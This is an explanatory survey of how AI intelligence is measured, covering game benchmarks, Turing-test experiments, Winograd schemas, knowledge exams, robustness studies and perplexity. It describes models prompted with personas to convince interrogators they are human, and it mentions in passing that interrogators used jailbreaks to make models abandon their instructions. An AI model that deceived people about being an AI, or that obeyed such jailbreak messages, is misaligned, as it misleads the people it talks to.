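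For a first version, the researchers took thousands of games from the top charts of Apple's App Store and the Steam store and kept 100 that were popular, quick to play and easy to score. A language model wrote a simplified version of each one, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. The adapted versions were new, which reduces contamination, and 90 of them remain private. Both human and model players could still have known the originals.

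The human baseline came from 106 people recruited online. Each played ten games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played for two minutes of game time. Models respond too slowly for live play, so the harness paused the game every second. The model then received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose its actions for the next second.

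The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median person's score on each game is 100. Models scored less than 1% of the human score on 30 to 40% of the games and usually 10 to 30% on the others, though they beat the median person on a few easy ones. They also took roughly 12 to 20 times as long as people, mostly because of the time they spent thinking during pauses. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

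Ying and colleagues used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, and counted any score below 1 as 1. This makes the models look somewhat worse than an ordinary mean would. A model that scored 20 on 65 games and 1 on the other 35 would average about 7 this way, compared with 13 on an ordinary mean. The geometric mean is a defensible choice for a test of breadth, for the same reason that capping was for Atari, and either average would be far below 100.

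Ying and colleagues checked whether the models scored badly because the harness had them choose actions a second at a time, which is a handicap in fast games. The models did about as badly on puzzles and other games that need little timing. The result is good evidence that models from late 2025 were poor at picking up simple games, but much weaker evidence about their successors, because models improved very quickly during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games. The first 100 games were also mostly casual ones that people learn in a minute or two, so even a perfect score would show little about longer games.

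### Chess tournaments and Pokémon

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 so that language models could play games against each other. Its first event was a chess tournament for eight models. The models received each position as text, could not consult a chess program and got no list of legal moves. A model that proposed an illegal move had three more tries before it lost the game. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, while the Chinese model Kimi K2 lost all four of its games because it failed to find legal moves. In February 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing about hidden roles, and reported that its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings.

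These rankings compare the models with each other but not with people. Chess is also not new to these models, which were trained on thousands of books and websites about it. Still, a single language model can play chess, poker and Werewolf without separate training for each, whereas Agent57 needed a separately trained copy for each of its games.

Pokémon tests whether a model can keep working toward a goal over many hours. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model had beaten three of the eight gym leaders, who are the main bosses in Pokémon Red. Claude had a simple memory, images of the screen and a way to press buttons. An earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

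In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue, but with much more help. Joel Zhang, an engineer who did not work for Google, built a harness that read the game's memory, showed the model which squares it could walk on and kept a map of visited places. The model could also use specialized copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Zhang changed the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours. A second run, during which the harness stayed the same, took about half as long, still far more than the 30 or so hours a person typically needs. Gemini's success and Claude's partial progress are therefore weak evidence of which model was better at the game.

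Comparisons between models are more useful when the models get roughly the same help from their harnesses. In August 2025, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about a third as many steps as o3 needed with a similar harness. That is a real improvement in playing a long game, though both models were probably trained on many walkthroughs of Pokémon Red.

### The 101st game

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, participants in an online forum argued about which kind of success would be better evidence of general intelligence. One wanted to give the most credit to a system that had learned 100 games and then played a 101st extremely well on its first try. The system could not have trained on that last game. A language model, by contrast, can pass an exam after reading textbooks and old questions, so a pass is impressive only if the model has not studied for the exam. The same participant admitted that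 this is hard to arrange, because the easiest way to train a model is on all the text in existence.

The other participant replied that exam-passing language models already existed and were remarkably general, while self-play had not worked very well for building general game players. More chess training would make GPT-4 better at chess, but probably no better at the American law school entrance exam. Self-play also needs a way to score results, and nobody has one for judging whether a novel is better than what George R. R. Martin would write. The first participant thought this hardly mattered, since a machine that could do construction, driving, logistics and programming would be general enough even if it couldn't write good fiction.

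The participants disagreed partly about which training method will lead to AGI, and the second had good reason to doubt self-play. The first had the better argument about what counts as evidence, provided the 101st game is unlike the other 100. A system that has practised on 100 shooting games could play another one well using only narrow skills.

The AI GameStore results support this. The models tested could pass demanding professional exams, yet the best of them scored less than a tenth of the median person's score on games that people learn within two minutes. Their exam results were a poor predictor of how well they would handle new tasks.

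A system might play every new game brilliantly and still be unable to summarize a contract or comfort a friend, so success at new games could not establish generality alone. A system that also passed an exam would be much more convincing, since having read the textbook helps with the exam but does almost nothing for an unfamiliar game.

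## Conversation and the Turing test

Turing built his imitation game on the idea that an examiner who can ask about anything does not need a separate test for each ability. He opened his 1950 paper by asking whether machines can think, but soon dropped the question. He thought it absurd to answer it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", since that would call for something like a Gallup poll.

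Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Most later versions simplify the game by having a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

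Conducting the test in writing removes differences that have nothing to do with thought. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His specimen questions asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagined an interrogator questioning a poet about replacing "a summer's day" in a line with "a spring day" or "a winter's day".

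Several follow-up questions like these will usually expose a stock answer. Engineers could write a narrow program for sonnets or sums, but they cannot know what the interrogator will ask about next. A machine without general intelligence should therefore be very unlikely to pass, as long as the interrogator moves between subjects and presses for details.

### Short contests and ELIZA

Turing also predicted in 1950 that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. Contest organisers later treated this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014, one group announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed because it persuaded 33% of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its ignorance to the boy's age and its odd replies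 to his limited English.

The Loebner Prize, a series of practical Turing tests that began in 1991, had already shown that a well-chosen role can help a program seem human. The first contest limited each program to one topic, and the winner's was whimsical conversation, in which a nonsensical reply can pass for a joke. Plaat objects that the Turing test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a person, so a machine can do worse by appearing too clever. Turing had anticipated this in his example of an imaginary machine that takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

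Human judges can also see intelligence in a very simple program. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The philosopher Ned Block describes how it worked in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The program looked for keywords that Weizenbaum had ranked and chose a reply linked to the highest-ranking one. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA asked what else came to mind about their father, because "father" outranked "everybody". It could also turn a statement into a question by exchanging "you" and "I". When it found no keyword, it went back to an earlier remark containing "my" or used a stock reply.

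Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find its limits. Therapist was also an ideal role for it, since therapists can answer a question with another question and don't need to know anything about the patient's life. ELIZA's success is good evidence that an unsuspecting person supplies much of the meaning in a conversation, but weaker evidence about interrogators who know that one of their two partners is a machine.

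### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with such interrogators in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), describes 1,023 games played by 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

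The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The interrogator then said which was human, how confident they were and why. This format is harder for the machine than a chat with one partner, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person. Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time.

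Jones and Bergen tested three language models, plus ELIZA as a check that interrogators were paying attention. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it facts about the game and recent news. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had picked this persona and these two models because they did best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

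| System | Chosen as human by undergraduates | Chosen as human by Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human significantly more often than the real people were in both groups. LLaMa achieved this only with the Prolific participants, and its result with the undergraduates was not significantly different from 50%. Both passed by the usual standard, which is that interrogators cannot reliably identify the human. A commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues later cited the GPT-4.5 result in arguing that AGI had already arrived.

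GPT-4.5's score fell by about half, from 73%, when the researchers left out the persona, and its remaining lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, so much of the difference between a low score and a high one can come from how a system talks. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

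Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That seems right. But they concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves which behaviour would seem human, even when told the purpose of the game. The persona prompt made up for this modest gap in the models' ability to understand people.

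Jones and Bergen make the bolder claim that superficial tricks alone could not produce success, because the machine had to seem more human than half of the people it faced. This argument depends on interrogators judging something deep, and their stated reasons suggest they did not. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style, such as typos, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something. The real people also had no coaching in how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

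Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so sarcastic or rude. They were comparing each witness with their idea of a chatbot, and that idea changes as people use new systems. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) applies the same logic to a different target, with one language model trying to convince another that they are the same model. A person would presumably fail that test despite having general intelligence.

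The result is strong evidence that the 2025 models could pass for a human stranger in a short chat. It is much weaker evidence of the broad competence Turing had in mind, because few interrogators tested for it.

### Longer and harder versions

Five minutes gives an interrogator little time to change the subject, so Jones and Bergen ran a further study with a 15-minute limit. It had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages, up from eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time made ELIZA somewhat easier to spot but did not help interrogators identify the language models.

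Other versions have given mixed results:

- **Finnish.** *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a language model that passed in Finland. The researchers had expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because models train on far less Finnish than English.
- **Group discussions.** In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared discussions among several people with ones that GPT-4o or Llama 3 had written. They picked out the human conversation 61% of the time, and the length of the conversation had no significant overall effect.
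- **Speech.** Human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time in *Human or Machine?* (2026), so the voice systems tested were easier to detect than the best text models.

Using expert interrogators is a more important variation. Jones and Bergen found that participants who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, but they left testing specialists in AI or psychology to later work. Specialists might well do better. The most accurate interrogators in the five-minute games typed nonsense or tried jailbreaks, which are messages meant to make a model abandon its instructions, and people who study these models know many more such methods. However, a judge who uses them may detect a machine without learning whether it is intelligent.

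Experts in other subjects could ask more revealing questions. *Cultural Competence in Context* mentions a test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about how climbing feels physically. Jones and Bergen's interrogators learned little from questions about ordinary human experiences such as being in love, perhaps because people have written so much about these experiences.

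In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much more demanding version of the test by 2029. Three judges will each interview a machine and three people, spending two hours with each. That gives the judges time for the kind of questioning Turing described, though they may not use it that way.

### Block's table of replies

Block argued that even if a machine answered everything excellent judges asked sensibly, this would not prove that it was intelligent, by which he meant that it had thought or reason. He set out to refute a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

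Block's counterexample is a machine that replies by looking up stored conversations. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is finite, and a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say at each point. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because anything clever it says, such as a pun, was thought of by one of the programmers.

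He compares it to a person who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but the person deserves no credit for them.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each possible question saves a lot of space, but not enough. Even an eight-message chat has four questions, and with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, there are 10⁶⁰ branches, far more than the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

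Block answered that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He was right on that point, because a single imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as sensible conversation.

Evidence does not have to meet that standard. Its strength depends on how likely an actual machine without general intelligence is to pass, and an impossible machine adds nothing to that probability. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this reply in 2007. Any machine small enough to exist must produce most of its answers by some procedure far more compact than a list, and a long, unrestricted conversation tests how widely that procedure works. LLaMa-3.1-405B stores only 405 billion numbers, so it cannot be Block's machine, and it often writes sentences that nobody stored.

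Block also made a more practical suggestion, which this reply does not rule out. People in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only has to match them could combine a small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought such a hybrid might be physically possible. The worry is real for short tests, because small talk is repetitive and a language model has been trained on many versions of the usual questions. A hybrid would have much more trouble with an hour of questions that each depend on the previous answer. A long conversation with an inquisitive judge is therefore better evidence against such a hybrid than a five-minute chat about someone's day.

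### Fluency and thought

Short chats are weak evidence partly because a system can write well without being able to do much else. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) divides command of language into two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "the keys to the cabinet are here" rather than "is here". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, for example to work out from a description that the keys must be in the locked cabinet and that a different plan is needed.

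Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal language skills but uneven functional ones, which often required special training or help from other software. They based the distinction on evidence that the human brain uses different mechanisms for the two.

Much of this evidence comes from the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues. They find each volunteer's language areas by scanning the brain while the person reads sentences and then strings of made-up words. They scan the same person again during other tasks. The areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little, if at all, to arithmetic, logic or music.

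People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide a second kind of evidence. *Large Language Models* (2023) summarises findings that some people with limited formal competence can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and reason about what others are thinking. In 2005, the psychologist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men who had severe trouble with grammar. The men could not reliably use word order to tell who had done what to whom, but they solved arithmetic problems in which the order of the numbers and the position of brackets changed the answer.

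Patients with aphasia are good evidence that an adult can think without much language. But anyone who doubts that conversation is a marker of progress toward general AI needs evidence of language without much thought, which aphasia does not provide. People who speak fluently despite serious intellectual impairments are a closer match, though even they usually understand a great deal about everyday life.

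People may also need language to develop abilities they can later use without it. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms for language and thought in the adult brain do not show that the two develop separately. Most adults with aphasia had decades of normal language before their injury. Research on deaf people in Nicaragua supports the objection. Those who had learned an early, limited form of the country's new sign language did worse at predicting the behaviour of someone with a false belief, and improved as they learned more words for mental states.

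The comparison is weaker still for machines. A child learns about objects and people by seeing and handling them as well as by hearing about them. A language model learns both grammar and most of what it knows about the world from the same training on text, so there is no obvious reason for the two to end up in separate parts of the model.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the internal circuits that five models used for ten tasks. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks or with each other. The models showed no clear equivalent of the brain's single language network, although a circuit for one formal task could to some extent perform another.

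The behaviour of language models is better evidence than neuroscience that machines can be fluent without reasoning well. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020 but often failed at simple arithmetic. R1-Zero's base model could already write fluently before DeepSeek's training made it much better at competition mathematics. The distinction between formal and functional competence is therefore useful whether or not models resemble brains.

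Fluency was therefore a poor guide to how well those models could reason. Some fluent models can reason, however, as R1-Zero's improvement shows. To test functional competence, an interrogator has to ask questions that a model cannot answer with good grammar and a plausible manner alone. Researchers have tried to write such questions in advance, including the short pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas, so that the result would not depend on what a particular judge asked.

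## Tests of language understanding and knowledge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought a machine could too easily evade questions in free conversation. In 2010 he proposed replacing the Turing test with short written puzzles about pronouns. In one, the machine is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and must say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase.

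A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the original example in 1972. In his version, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence, and because "they" advocated it in the other.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test depends on deception, since a machine has to invent personal details, such as its height and who its parents are, to pass as human. Judges can also disagree about the same transcript. The paper proposed a test made of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Each puzzle has one right answer, so a computer can mark it, and a machine can't score by joking or changing the subject.

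The paired sentences were meant to block shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun gets the "big" sentence right and the "small" one wrong. Because the examiner chooses between them at random, it scores 50% on average, as does a program that relies on any other clue that does not depend on the changed word. Levesque and his co-authors also ruled out sentences such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant". Pills cannot be pregnant, so a program could find the answer without using the rest of the sentence.

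The remaining questions seemed to need common sense. To solve the trophy puzzle, people use the knowledge that an object doesn't fit when it is too large or its container is too small. Levesque and colleagues thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about words could produce the right switch in Winograd's example. They expected success to come from programs that stored everyday knowledge in a formal language and reasoned with it, though they left other researchers free to try statistics. In effect, they thought a system without common sense had almost no chance of passing.

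### How language models reached 90%

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs entered, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% by November, compared with about 95% for people.

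In one common method, these systems replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and picked the version that a language model rated as more probable. Researchers also fine-tuned their models, which means they trained them further on similar puzzles. The systems did not store facts about trophies in a formal language.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1% result in *WinoGrande* but doubted that it showed common sense. They suspected that people who write puzzles leave accidental clues in them, so they built a larger and harder set. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences and had other workers check them. They then used a language model to convert about 47,000 of the surviving questions into lists of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on those numbers and removed the questions that the classifiers could usually answer, repeating this until 12,282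 remained.

In one discarded pair of questions, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting" in one version and because he found them dull in the other. A program can work out what "them" refers to in both versions by matching pleasant words with pleasant ones and unpleasant with unpleasant. The people who wrote the questions had probably not noticed this pattern. On the questions that remained after filtering, the best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people.

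Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for leftover clues in the original Winograd schemas by removing the information needed to answer them. They tested RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after it had been fine-tuned on WinoGrande. With both nouns removed from each sentence, leaving text like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", the model still chose the right noun 60.7% of the time. Given only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun, it scored 64.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so some of the schemas did contain clues.

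They also gave credit only when the model solved both sentences in a pair, which lowered its score from 89.7% to 79.4%. Random mistakes alone would produce a drop of about that size, because a system that answers 89.7% of questions correctly and errs at random would get both sentences right about 80% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that the progress came mostly from training on practice puzzles, because models without that training did no better than chance under their stricter scoring. This explanation fits later models less well. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples rather than tens of thousands. Contamination might explain some of that score, since the questions had been public for years and some of the original Winograd schemas were in GPT-3's training data.

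Two of the challenge's creators, Davis and Morgenstern, were among the five researchers who wrote a retrospective in 2022, after the test had been beaten. They judged that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed as a test of common sense. They wrote that their main mistake was to assume that machines would have to solve the puzzles the way people do. Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in a 2011 email, predicting that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem.

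Kocijan and colleagues also found that the schemas covered too little of common sense. Only one dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs, and almost none dealt with practical crafts. They doubted that any benchmark made of many small examples of one simple task could test common sense adequately. Longer tasks with free-form answers might test it better, but are much harder to mark.

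This criticism shows that a high score is weak evidence of common sense, but it doesn't show that the models lack it. A low score would still count against a system.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers had meanwhile begun to combine language tasks into larger benchmarks. GLUE, released in 2018, had nine tasks. Models had to judge, for example, whether a film review was favourable or whether one sentence followed from another, and one task used Winograd schemas. When models passed the human score within about a year, some of the same researchers released SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks.

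Models also took shortcuts on language tests. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested models trained on one of GLUE's inference tasks. The models tended to assume that a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words. For example, they would accept that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

MMLU, released in 2020, shifted the emphasis to knowledge. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025, after leading models had nearly saturated MMLU. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 very difficult questions for it from specialists around the world.

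| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Human comparison | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (2018) | about 70 | 87.1 | 88.5 in July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | about 71 | 89.8 | 90.3 in January 2021 |
| MMLU (2020) | 43.9% | about 90% (estimate for experts) | about 92% in September 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | under 10% | none for the whole exam | 44.4% in February 2026, without tools |

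Models initially scored low on Humanity's Last Exam partly because the organisers tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A score near zero therefore did not mean that models knew almost nothing at expert level, and some of the later rise came from new models answering questions that the particular models used as filters had got wrong.

Errors in the answer keys make high scores hard to interpret. One review estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contained a mistake, so small differences between models that score above 90% mean little. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined in Humanity's Last Exam.

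Some MMLU questions are also easy to find online with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions, which found substantial matching text and the correct answer for 13.8%. Models could have seen those questions in training, but the search doesn't show that they did. The paper also reports that rewording questions lowered average scores, but that result is hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, scored only 29.2% on the original wording, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test.

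High scores on exams such as MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam are not necessary for general intelligence, since online workers without specialist training scored 34.5% on MMLU and almost nobody could pass Humanity's Last Exam. High scores are also not sufficient, and "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the exam, states that a high score would not by itself indicate AGI.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

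In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their objection would apply even to a test with no shortcuts or leaked questions.

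"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes excellent at predicting how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering in place of one of them.

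The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining person describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply that this is a cool idea, because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. But when a bear attacks and the person asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it replied with nonsense.

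Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This disproves any prediction that systems trained on text would always fail on such questions, but it doesn't settle whether they understand the advice. Bender and Koller could reply that people have written a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus in their thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from.

A stronger reply is that text preserves some of the structure of the world it describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned something about the board from form alone, although nothing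 connected what it learned to a physical board.

Whether that connection is necessary depends partly on what counts as meaning. The computer scientist Christopher Manning argued in 2022 that meaning comes in degrees. Someone who has only read that a shehnai is an Indian instrument like an oboe knows part of what the word means, and would know more after holding one and hearing it played.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell describes the same disagreement among AI researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires a model of the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

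Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone, and accepted that other kinds of data might supply some meaning. Many current systems fall outside that claim because developers also train them on images, and use human ratings and the results of running computer code as feedback. Their octopus example is still a useful warning to people who write tests, because the octopus could answer familiar messages without understanding them, and only an unfamiliar message revealed this.

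### Mitchell's four missing checks

Mitchell argues that most studies of AI systems report how many benchmark questions a model got right and then stop. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture she gave in December 2025, she lists four things they leave out:

- **Consistency:** whether the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question.
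- **Robustness:** whether it copes with changes to the question that would not affect a person's answer.
- **Generalisation:** whether it also does well on other tests of the same ability.
- **Mechanism:** how it arrives at its answers.

She compares this with the care psychologists take in studying animals. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a panel of experts accepted the ability as genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Giving him more sums would not have revealed this, because he would have kept getting them right.

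Researchers had made two of these checks on the Winograd schemas. WinoGrande tested generalisation, and the sentences with missing nouns offered some evidence of how models reached their answers. Both checks changed what researchers could conclude from the 90% score.

Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis tested robustness with puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, for example, then pqrs should change to pqrt. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell kept the puzzles but changed the alphabet, either reordering some of its letters or using symbols instead. The GPT models did substantially worse. People did about as well as before, so the new alphabets probably had not made the puzzles much harder for anyone who understood the rule.

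Researchers at Apple found a similar weakness in arithmetic. When they added irrelevant details to school word problems, every model they tested did substantially worse. One problem, for example, mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, which doesn't affect how many there are.

### Altered riddles in 2026

These experiments used models that are now old. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested the robustness of nine models, including several from early 2026. It used 30 well-known riddles, each altered slightly to remove the trick. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so the obvious answer, that there are four people, is correct.

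Each model answered every question ten times. One hundred people recruited at Princeton University answered six questions each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Most of the models treated the altered riddles as if they still contained a trick. To check whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Across the models, better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on the original and lower accuracy on the altered version.

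But Gemini did much better than Claude on the altered riddles, even though the two models had memorised equally many of the originals. It also beat the human average on both the original and altered versions. Memorising a riddle therefore does not prevent a model from detecting changes to it, and not all language models have this weakness.

Some of the altered questions are odd enough that a careful reader might suspect a trick. One describes a boat filled with people, adds that there is more than a single person on board, and asks how that is possible. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick is reasonable when a question looks like a riddle, but they point out that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick answer. People usually took the same questions literally.

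The comparison was less fair in another respect, because the people had no time limit, while the researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The results are good evidence that many models from early 2026 still gave the familiar answer to an altered question when they replied quickly. They do not show whether these models would make the same mistake after reasoning at length.

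## Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

Exams such as MMLU need people to write the questions and check the answers, and the exams soon become too easy for models. Another approach is to give a model text it has never seen and measure how well it predicts each next word. Nobody has to write questions, because the next word in the text is the answer.

Some words are hard to predict without understanding what came before. Sutskever's example is a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the clues, not just know grammar and common surnames. The next line of a proof likewise depends on what the earlier lines established. Predicting every kind of text well should therefore take many different abilities, which is why some researchers treat it as a marker of general intelligence.

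Some words take almost no thought to predict, such as "time" after "once upon a". The more a good score depends on these easy words, the less it shows about intelligence.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score it by taking the probability it gave to each token that actually came next and averaging the negative logarithms:

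cross-entropy = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Log-perplexity is another name for this average, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from.

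Developers also call this quantity the loss, because they adjust a model to reduce it during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

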